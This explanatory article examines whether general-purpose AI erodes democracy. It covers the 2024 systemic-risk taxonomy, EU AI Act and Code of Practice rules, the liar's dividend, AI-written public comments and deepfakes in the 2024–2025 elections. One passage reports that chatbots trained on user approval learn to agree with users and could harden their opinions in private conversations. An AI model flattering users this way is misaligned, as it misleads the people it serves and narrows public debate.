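# Democratic erosion as a systemic risk from general-purpose AI

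## The democracy category in the 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks

Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening, from within, of a democracy's elections, public debate, checks on those in power, or public trust in its institutions. Political scientists use the term, often interchangeably with "backsliding", to distinguish this slow process from a coup. They usually describe elected governments that pack courts, pressure broadcasters and rewrite electoral rules through a series of steps that are often lawful. Hungary after 2010 is the standard example. Because no single step ends democracy, observers tend to disagree about when erosion began and how far it has gone.

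General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Since these models reached a mass public, researchers and regulators have asked whether they could speed up democratic erosion. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the large-scale dangers that academics attribute to AI into 13 categories, one of which is Democracy. Risto Uuk, the lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and at the university KU Leuven.

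The entry is one line: "The erosion of democratic processes and public trust in social/political institutions." It does not specify who causes the erosion, so it would cover a government that dismantles its courts, a foreign state that spreads forgeries, and a public that stops believing anything. This is broader than political scientists' usage, which normally refers to erosion that someone carries out.

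### "Systemic" in EU law

Uuk and colleagues took their definition of systemic risk from the EU's 2024 AI Act, not from finance, where the term means the danger that connected failures bring down a whole financial system. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers.

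That definition does not mention democracy, but the preamble, which guides how the law is read, does. In the European Commission's published text, the examples of systemic risk in *Recital 110* include "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

The requirement that a risk be specific to the most capable models is poorly suited to threats to democracy. Someone can fake a recording of a candidate with a small model that anyone can download. The recording could seriously harm an election, but on a strict reading of Article 3(65) this would not be a systemic risk. Uuk and colleagues quote the Act's wording but apply it loosely, as a label for "large-scale societal risks", and the papers they reviewed cover all kinds of AI.

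The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, as distinct from misuse and malfunction. Under that definition, a covert disinformation campaign would count primarily as misuse.

### How Uuk and colleagues built the taxonomy

The team searched three databases (Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein) and found 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled their disagreements by discussion, checked 112 documents more closely and kept 86. They used these to draw up the 13 categories and 50 "sources" of risk, meaning causes or contributing factors.

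They did this last step through what they call a rapid review, in which they went through the 86 documents and noted which risks and sources came up. They left the fuller procedure, with systematic coding of the texts and several rounds of revision, for a later version.

The search terms matter a good deal for the Democracy category because each paired a phrase for AI with a phrase for large-scale harm, such as "existential risk", "systemic risk" or "societal impact", and none mentioned elections, voters, disinformation or democracy. The search would have missed a study of how deepfakes (images, clips or recordings that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen) affect voters' attitudes if the study never used a phrase like "societal impact". About a fifth of the 86 titles mention existential or catastrophic risk, and only one names harm to democracy.

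### Democracy and its neighbours

Three other categories are closely related to Democracy. One of them, Information, covers large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things. Like fake medical advice, a forged recording of an election official announcing the wrong polling day belongs there because it is false content. The recording also belongs under Democracy because it may keep people from voting or make them distrust the electoral authority.

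The Power category covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever controls AI. This could happen through ordinary commercial success, without disrupting elections. The Governance category covers the difficulty of governing AI and the regulatory failures that follow, whereas the Democracy category covers failures of the political system.

The categories still overlap. In one passage that Uuk and colleagues quote from the reviewed papers, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that a few people controlling superhuman AIs would hold unprecedented power, in contradiction with the principle of democracy. This warning fits both the Power and Democracy categories. Anyone totalling the evidence for Democracy has to decide first what to count under related categories instead, and the one-line descriptions give little help.

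### From sources to erosion

Uuk and colleagues do not match their 50 sources to the 13 categories. The discussion below is therefore an interpretation, and it covers only the five sources most clearly related to democracy.

"Ability to persuade" is the most direct route. If AI can produce tools that change people's opinions, a party or a foreign state could shift enough voters to decide a close election, perhaps without those voters knowing who was talking to them. "Widespread use of persuasion tools" has a nearly circular description (widespread use could lead to systemic harm), but it suggests a separate route. Once every campaign and lobby uses such tools, citizens may come to treat all political argument as manipulation, and trust would fall even if no votes changed.

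The difficulty of telling synthetic content from authentic material may lead people both to believe forgeries and to dismiss genuine recordings. Surveillance capabilities come closest to what political scientists usually mean by erosion, because an elected government could use them to watch journalists and opponents, some of whom would then keep quiet. The fifth source, the challenge of "perceiving, measuring, and recognizing harm", is a reason why erosion might go uncorrected once under way, though it doesn't cause erosion by itself.

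Some of the 50 are hastily drafted. For example, the one labeled "Limitations in model generative accuracy" describes convincing deepfakes, which are closer to the opposite problem.

### What the entry can and cannot support

Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy "purely descriptive". It documents what academic authors have written, and they take no position on whether any of it is plausible. They list the categories alphabetically and do not rank them by severity or likelihood. They acknowledge that a significant portion of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and they included these to capture a wider range of views in a young field.

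The presence of Democracy on the list shows that scholars worry about it, but not that the worry is well founded. The paper's appendix reproduces about twenty passages on democracy from the reviewed papers. Most are claims that something could happen, such as deepfakes affecting election results or mass unemployment bringing populists to power. None reports a measured effect on a vote or on trust. Several concern social-media recommendation systems, voter profiling or troll farms, which long predate chatbots and do not need a general-purpose model.

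The fuller version does not seem to have appeared. The preprint listing for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* shows a single submission, on 24 November 2024. Researchers still use that first version. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), for example, draws on it for democratic erosion and other societal threats. Uuk has meanwhile worked on a larger database of AI risks as a co-author of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 team had hoped to integrate its own list with that database.

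### Gradual harm, and what would count as evidence

In the conclusion of the taxonomy paper, Uuk and colleagues write that systemic harms are usually "cumulative and aggregate effects", closer to climate change than to sudden events. They offer no data for this, but they quote the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. She argues that one use of an AI system may harm a person too slightly for that person to bother challenging it, but that the same practice repeated across a society can do damage that shows only years later, when it is very hard to trace to a particular system or company.

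If this is right, an election without disruption is weak evidence against the Democracy entry, which does not claim that elections will be disrupted. A large volume of AI-made political content is weak evidence for the entry, since the content may not change anyone's beliefs, and even if it does, institutions may not weaken. Studies that track the same countries over years would provide better evidence. They could measure, for example, confidence in the electoral authority or the losers' readiness to accept a result. Ideally, they would compare places where people saw a lot of AI content with places where they saw little. Such comparisons are hard to make, and where trust was already falling before chatbots arrived, a further fall proves little about AI. Experiments can test individual steps in the process, such as whether a conversation with a chatbot changes a voter's mind, but they cannot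 show how an institution changes over a decade.

If no single election could count as evidence against a gradual danger, those who see the danger as gradual need to propose some other test that could. The comparison with climate change makes their evidence look a little stronger than it is, because climate scientists had long temperature records and a well-understood physical mechanism, and research on AI and democracy has nothing as good.

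### What experts thought would help

A companion survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), came out the same month, with Uuk as the only author common to both papers. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 responded, and about 13 of them (17%) specialized in democratic processes. The respondents judged whether each of 27 measures by AI companies would effectively reduce four risks, including "negative effects on democratic processes", such as effects on civil discourse and electoral procedures. They were asked to make the generous assumption that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

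Across the four risks, between 70% and 91% of respondents agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would work, and between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would. For democratic processes, therefore, at least 70% agreed on reporting and information sharing, and at least 62% agreed on audits.

The written comments are less favorable. Respondents repeatedly thought a measure suited chemical weapons or attacks on infrastructure but doubted its use for democracy, where the harm is "diffuse" and hard to define. They said this about input and output filters, identity checks on customers, and thresholds at which development must stop. They also noted that emergency drills suit fast-moving crises. Some thought even incident reporting, the most popular measure, was less useful for democracy, and one respondent thought it better suited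 to discrete harms than to cumulative ones. Another doubted that protecting the most advanced models from theft would do much about misinformation, since weaker public models may be enough to produce it. Disclosure of how companies make high-stakes decisions was one of the few measures that respondents thought particularly useful for democratic risks.

The list of 27 measures also left out labels for AI-generated content and restrictions on deepfakes of specific people, so the 76 experts in the main survey never rated the two remedies that people most readily associate with elections. At a preparatory workshop, 15 participants had rated 37 measures, and these two were among the five they rated lowest. One participant observed that bad actors have open-source alternatives.

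### The Code of Practice and the law now in force

The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out two ways a risk can get onto a company's list of systemic risks.

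Four risks are always on a company's list of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the Code notes that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes". The company must also list further risks that its model could pose, using examples that include democratic processes and the concentration of power, and then determine which are systemic in its case.

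The Code therefore covers democratic erosion only in part. A company that signs must always examine whether its model could manipulate a population, but it need not reach any conclusion about the slower loss of trust that might come from a flood of undirected synthetic content. The Code also counts speed among the features that contribute to systemic risk. Harm that builds up over years fits that feature poorly, though it may fit another, which is that the damage is hard to reverse.

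European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls for a separate category on civic discourse and elections, modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The organisation overstated its case when it wrote that the Code mentions democracy-related risks only under manipulation, since democratic processes are also among the examples for the company's own list. Its complaint about vagueness is better founded, because the Code has nothing specific on voter suppression, forged election records or opaque use of AI by public administrations. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, similarly found that the four compulsory risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the taxonomy.

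Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*,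 SCL (2025) gave 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market.

The rule that most directly affects campaigns is outside the Code and applies whether or not a model is advanced. Since the same day in August, anyone who publishes a deepfake in the EU in the course of business or public work has had to disclose it, and AI providers have had to build machine-readable marks into synthetic content. Older systems have a grace period for marking that ends on 2 December 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The workshop participants had placed this kind of labelling near the bottom of their list of remedies.

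## The case that AI weakens elections, public debate and institutions

Several authors have since made the case that Uuk and colleagues left open, and its best versions do not depend on a deepfake deciding an election. Jackson and Woolley (2025) consider longer-term risks in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*. Dean Jackson is a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, and Samuel Woolley studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh. In the Spanish edition, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), they concede that the 2024 elections supported the view that fast, cheap content would not help propagandists much. The dangers they take seriously are years or decades away, and they think the outcome depends on choices that politicians and companies are making now.

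Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make this case more systematically in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. Their working draft has 28 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, though a note warns that not every author endorses every claim. They describe government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, letters, complaints and lawsuits, institutions turn these into decisions, and officials explain the decisions in a form that citizens can challenge. They argue that AI can weaken the links between these stages even if everything it produces is harmless. For example, even a perfectly honest and obedient model can write far more polite letters to an agency than its staff can read.

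*Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls such dangers "sociopolitical risks", meaning threats to a society's capacity to articulate its interests and realize them through institutions. Its argument and wording are so close to the working draft's that it hardly counts as independent support.

### Cheap deception and persuasion

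Anyone can now produce a plausible article, recording or video for almost no money, but checking one still takes a person's time. For example, a forged robocall in President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in 2024 and prompted a multistate investigation. When content arrives faster than people can check it, platforms rely more on automated signals such as watch time and repetition across accounts, which an organized group can fake. Anyone who wants to correct a false claim then has to find its many variants, trace them, write a reply and get it seen on the same crowded channels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that accurate material can also overwhelm checkers, because it takes just as long to verify.

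Jackson and Woolley give less weight to the volume of AI-generated content. They point out that the internet was already saturated and that persuading people of what they already believe doesn't require sophisticated technology. If attention was already the scarce resource, more content changes little.

The argument about persuasion concerns private conversations more than mass broadcasting. Research going back to the 1940 US presidential election suggests that media mostly reinforce people's views and seldom change them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this, and agree that fears about online "filter bubbles" went too far. They think chatbots are different because a chatbot can answer one person's particular doubts, adjust when that person pushes back, and remember the exchange. Companies also train chatbots partly on users' approval, which teaches the chatbots to agree with users.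 Over months, a user's opinions could harden in conversations that nobody else sees or can dispute. The range of public arguments could also shrink because millions of people draft and think with the same few models.

According to the draft, this hardening would require assistants to displace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory to become common, and companies to put keeping users ahead of correcting them. The studies it cites test single steps, such as whether a chatbot adapts its vocabulary to a user's politics, but not the hardening itself.

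### The liar's dividend

Forgeries may also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Once voters know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is fake. Some voters become unsure, supporters gain a reason to stay loyal, and the scandal does the politician less damage than it should. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. The tactic is older than today's AI tools. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

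Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by calling real scandals fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched the video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw, at random, either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

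Politicians gained support by falsely claiming that written reports about them were fake. Across the four experiments, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. By the field's standards, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the politician claim the report was fake. People from the opposing party also became less opposed to the politician.

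It mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain (0.14 standard deviations, for blaming opponents), in the later experiment, just after the 2022 midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest this was because partisan feeling was strong or because more people had heard of deepfakes. The share who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments.

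It is less clear how the lie works. Only the last experiment, which used a more direct question, found that the lie reduced belief in the scandal. In that experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw the story called fake. A single claim of fakery did not measurably reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although in most of the experiments fewer than 30% of participants trusted the media to begin with.

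In an experiment by Schiff and colleagues with 2,996 people, a politician gained 0.10 standard deviations more support by calling a damaging story fake than by apologizing. Calling it fake had an advantage of only 0.06 over a plain denial, which is the most important comparison for the argument about AI, and that difference could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that liars may gain no more today than they always have. They also suggest that distrust may now make plain denials more effective too, which their design could not test.

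These experiments predate the video generators that anyone can now use. Viewers have less reason to trust a video in 2026 than they did in 2021. If video no longer offers the protection it did then, the liar's dividend is probably larger than the experiments found, and repeating the video comparison would show it.

### Letters and comments as a signal

Legislators and agencies learn what the public wants partly from what people write to them. The effort of writing a thoughtful letter has been a sign that the sender cares, and it has also kept the volume of letters within what staff can read. Language models remove most of that effort.

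AI can distort public consultation even without fraud. Suppose an agency verifies the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed rule. If most of them used a chatbot, the agency can no longer tell whether a long, well-argued comment took a weekend or a minute to write, and it misreads the public as a result. It could sort the comments with AI, but sorting errors would then affect who gets a hearing. It could require more complicated submissions or charge for faster handling, but organizations with staff and money would cope with that better than individuals. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, another *Journal of Democracy* essay, raises a related concern about referendums that citizens initiate. When AI drafts the law and helps mobilize support for it, such votes become cheaper and more frequent, and the essay warns that they could turn into "engines of plebiscitarian instability".

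In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the best-known test, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then used these as examples for GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators and counted the replies. Overall, the reply rate for GPT-3's letters was only 2 percentage points lower than for the students' letters. The rates were virtually the same on gun control and health policy, and the gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

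GPT-3 is now several generations old, and it made mistakes that newer models rarely make. For example, one letter signed "Rebecca Johnson" described its writer as a single father. The gap would probably be smaller today. But a reply shows only that an office thought the letter worth answering, not whether the letter changed a vote. Legislators now also have reason to suspect that a machine wrote their mail, which they had little reason to do in 2020, and they may discount all of it, including letters people wrote themselves. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) proposes to study how awareness of AI-written messages affects political attitudes and behavior.

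*How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) also describes a benefit of chatbots, which can help someone deal with a bureaucracy or draft a letter they would otherwise never have written.

People were faking comments in public consultations on a mass scale before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. One organized campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student generated 7 million for the other side. The fakery was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique. It would be harder to spot if a language model wrote the comments, because it can make each one different.

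AI-generated comments may have influenced a vote in Southern California in June 2025, when the region's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Agenda items usually draw a handful of comments, but the *Los Angeles Times* later found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. GovTech republished the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

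The evidence does not fully support the headline. The reporters could not establish how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick denies that it fabricated messages or sent any without consent. Five replies are also too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. In June 2026, Planning Magazine wrote more cautiously that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal court had struck down a similar policy in Berkeley, the local US attorney had threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked the Attorney General to investigate the campaign, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* by the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

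US federal agencies may be less exposed than this local board, because the law does not require them to weigh how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both handled such comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law concerns the substance of distinct arguments. Flooding an agency could still bury the few useful comments, and the totals still make news. The totals could also be inflated without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, raised one count from 310 to over a million this way. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number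 was about 164,000.

### Concentrated power behind working elections

The most ambitious part of the argument is that AI could weaken democracy without deceiving anyone, by making governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments have answered to citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work, staff offices and fight. In their draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare governments that rely on AI to oil states, which rely on oil revenue instead of broad taxation and tend to be less accountable. If AI supplies the labor, the administration and some of the force, a government has less reason to make concessions to citizens and more reason to please the companies that run the AI. In the past, people who lost power in one area could use their power in another, as when the threat of unrest restrained a wealthy elite. The researchers particularly fear that AI weakens citizens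 in every area at once.

Jackson and Woolley reach a similar conclusion by considering the incentives of the wealthy. They argue that democracy survives under capitalism because the owners of capital need educated workers and therefore tolerate the workers' demands for redistribution. Owners who believe that AI can replace those workers have less reason to tolerate these demands. They might still want elections, since a powerful autocrat would threaten their independence, but the result would be "only the façade of democracy", in the words of the essay's English abstract.

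Some of the conditions for this already exist. Governments have used software for years to help decide medical claims, child-protection cases and housing aid, and anti-fraud algorithms have wrongly cut people off from benefits. US officials are starting to use AI to review contracts and detect fraud. They are also experimenting with using it to write regulations, and former federal officials warn that courts could overturn the results, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) from the Society of Environmental Journalists. News publishers are losing web traffic, and therefore revenue, as readers get answers from chatbots. A few companies control the advanced chips and much of the cloud computing that even freely downloadable models depend on.

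The remaining claims are forecasts. Nobody has shown that citizens have lost political leverage because AI replaced their labor. Jackson and Woolley cite research that links inequality to democratic decline, but they only predict that AI will widen inequality enough to matter. The draft itself describes autonomous military systems as "largely developmental". Several of the observed cases involve older, single-purpose software, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose models.

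General-purpose models could make unaccountable administration worse. A court can cross-examine an official, but a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. A model can also decide millions of cases, too many for people to review individually, and trade secrecy may prevent the people affected from learning how it works. A government that buys a model also gets, by default, the developer's rules about which requests to refuse. Countries with enough expertise can adapt an open model instead, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, but poorer countries may have to accept what the vendor offers.

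### Democratic decline before generative AI

The main objection to this case is that democracies were in trouble long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries moving toward autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The institute's liberal democracy index uses the judgments of thousands of experts to score countries from 0 to 1 on elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The world average peaked in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies.

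The methods are also old. Of the 44 governments, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society, neither of which requires a language model. In the United States, the score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral measures held steady "for now". That resembles the façade Jackson and Woolley describe, but Nord and colleagues attribute it to a president rapidly concentrating power. If another country keeps its elections but loses its checks on power in the 2030s, the pattern alone will not show that AI contributed.

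The decline began before generative AI, so generative AI cannot have started it. Generative AI may now be adding to the decline, for instance by making surveillance of opponents cheaper for governments that already wanted it. A global index cannot show whether this is happening, because it does not separate countries by how much they use AI.

Defenders of the argument can reply, as Nathalie Smuha does about AI harms in general, that slow damage is hard to trace to its cause. That makes the argument much harder to test. A forecast about the 2040s can't be proved wrong in the 2020s, and meanwhile its supporters can treat a disrupted election as confirmation and a smooth one as part of the façade. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make their argument easier to refute by saying that all seven of their failure modes are "already visible, to varying degrees". They also propose simulations to find,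 for example, the volume of comments at which a comment system stops conveying anything useful. But simulated citizens built from language models inherit those models' biases.

The draft also answers the objection that institutions will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press. It argues that they now have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI erodes the capacity they need to do so. But one of its own examples suggests that institutions can adapt quickly. In 2024 Taiwan brought 447 randomly selected citizens together in 44 online rooms to discuss deepfake advertisements that impersonated public figures. A law making platforms liable followed, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

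Parts of the argument could be proved wrong well before the 2040s. If AI is increasing the liar's dividend, calling a true story fake should by now work clearly better than simply denying it, and it should work against video. If letters to legislators are losing their value as a signal, legislators should answer fewer of them than in 2020, and the agencies that receive the most AI-written comments should be the first to restrict who may comment. If automation is making administration less accountable, people should find it harder to overturn a decision made with AI than the same decision made by an official.

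## The case that the effects have been small: elections from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying them. Dozens of countries were about to vote, and commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge". Researchers could check this prediction within a year, unlike the forecasts about citizens losing their political leverage, and it held up poorly. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how political creators use AI, describes the faking of events as limited compared with what researchers had expected.

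### Counting the fakes of 2024

The best-known count is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It covers all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the maker of each case meant to deceive anyone, and for the deceptive ones they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. They had predicted beforehand that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were also checking their own forecast.

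They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The largest group came from campaigns trying to improve their materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and openly used a voice clone to read them out. The 39 also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, which can cause unintended harm. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding those, 35 of the remaining 74 cases were deceptive.

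Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive case would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

Other trackers found more cases, but not a deluge. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 incidents of AI use across 50 countries, or about four per country.

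Cheap fakes, meaning misleading media made without AI, were much more common than AI-generated ones. The News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The techniques were simple. For example, someone cut the word "not" from a recording of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi.

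These are counts of items, but an item can do harm only if people see it. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, came closer to measuring exposure. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of Canada's April 2025 election and ran an AI-image detector on them, which flagged 5.9% of the images. In tests, the detector had missed 22% of AI images and wrongly flagged just under 1% of real ones, which would put the true share at about 6.6%. On X, the flagged images received only 0.5% of the views, and harmful political ones received 0.1%.

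Less reassuringly, Livernoche and colleagues also found that realistic fabrications, which could pass for news photographs, were rarer than most other kinds but drew more views than most of the political kinds. They conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fakes rather than from the volume of fakes. Their study did not cover TikTok or private messaging.

### Demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the small numbers in terms of supply and demand. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but the harder task is still getting it in front of people, whose attention is limited. People also look for information that fits what they already believe, and they check it less carefully. False stories therefore circulate mostly among those who already agree with them. A crude edit or a clip from a video game is good enough for that audience, and opponents won't believe the story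 however realistic it looks.

Siwei Lyu, who studies digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, similarly told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that AI's impact on the 2024 US election may have looked muted because traditional formats still worked better. *Generative Propaganda* adds a reason why deception was rare. Influencers and political consultants prefer AI content that is obviously artificial or that flatters their own side, because hidden deception could land them in court or ruin their reputations. The reputational risk is small, however, for anonymous accounts run from abroad.

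Kapoor and Narayanan also point to a long record of false alarms. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and people raised similar fears about Meta's open model LLaMA in 2023. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a US bill that would have made it a crime to edit a person's photograph without consent. This history is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable than GPT-2. The argument from demand is stronger because it does not depend on how good the tools are. If people accept or reject a fake according to what they already believe, better fakes change little. The Canadian result is a problem for this argument, though, because the realistic images there traveled further than most political fakes. More views need not mean more converts, but if realism helps a fake spread, then distribution depends partly on production.

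### New Hampshire, India and Romania

The forged Biden robocall in New Hampshire does not fit the demand argument well. It asked people not to vote in the state's January 2024 primary. It targeted Biden's own party and relied on reaching people who already trusted him, since they were the likeliest to follow a request that seemed to come from him.

Nobody has measured how many people stayed at home because of the fake Biden call. It cannot have changed the winner, because Biden won as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes, about twice the number of people who got the call. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many recipients believed the president was phoning them personally to tell them not to vote. They add that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that don't depend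 on AI. These points are fair, but the wide margin had nothing to do with the method, and the same call would be more serious before a close primary.

In India, parties used AI openly and on a large scale in the 2024 general election. WIRED reported that voters received more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Many of these calls came from the campaigns, and some greeted the voter by name. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people used hostile deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

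The Indian calls show the limits of their cost estimate. An actor can record one message for a few hundred dollars but could not greet millions of voters by name. AI let parties campaign in a way they could not have bought before. Whether it won any votes is unknown. Modi's party lost its majority and stayed in office through a coalition, but its rivals had the same tools, so the effect of the calls can't be inferred from the result.

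In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned as a likable AI-generated cartoon and won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan define misinformation as outright falsehood, which excludes the cartoon. They regard it as familiar propaganda that would have been cheap to draw by hand, and they may well be right about the cost. But finding little AI misinformation doesn't establish that AI had little influence, and readers of their essay can easily confuse the two claims.

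Romania is the only one of these countries where a court annulled an election over online manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, came first in the first round of the November 2024 presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Intelligence files released that week described some 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. Romanian officials pointed to Russia. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party that was running its own candidate.

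The court mentioned the opaque use of AI alongside other digital technologies in its reasoning. But the evidence made public was mainly about networks of accounts, hidden money and TikTok's recommendation system, which decides what users see. A language model may have helped write the accounts' comments, though nobody has shown how much it contributed. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had moved. The Romanian case therefore provides little evidence about generative AI. It does support the claim that distribution matters most, because Georgescu's promoters seem to have found a way to get their content in front of voters. It is also a reason not to read the 78-case analysis as showing that online manipulation in general is harmless.

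### Influence operations

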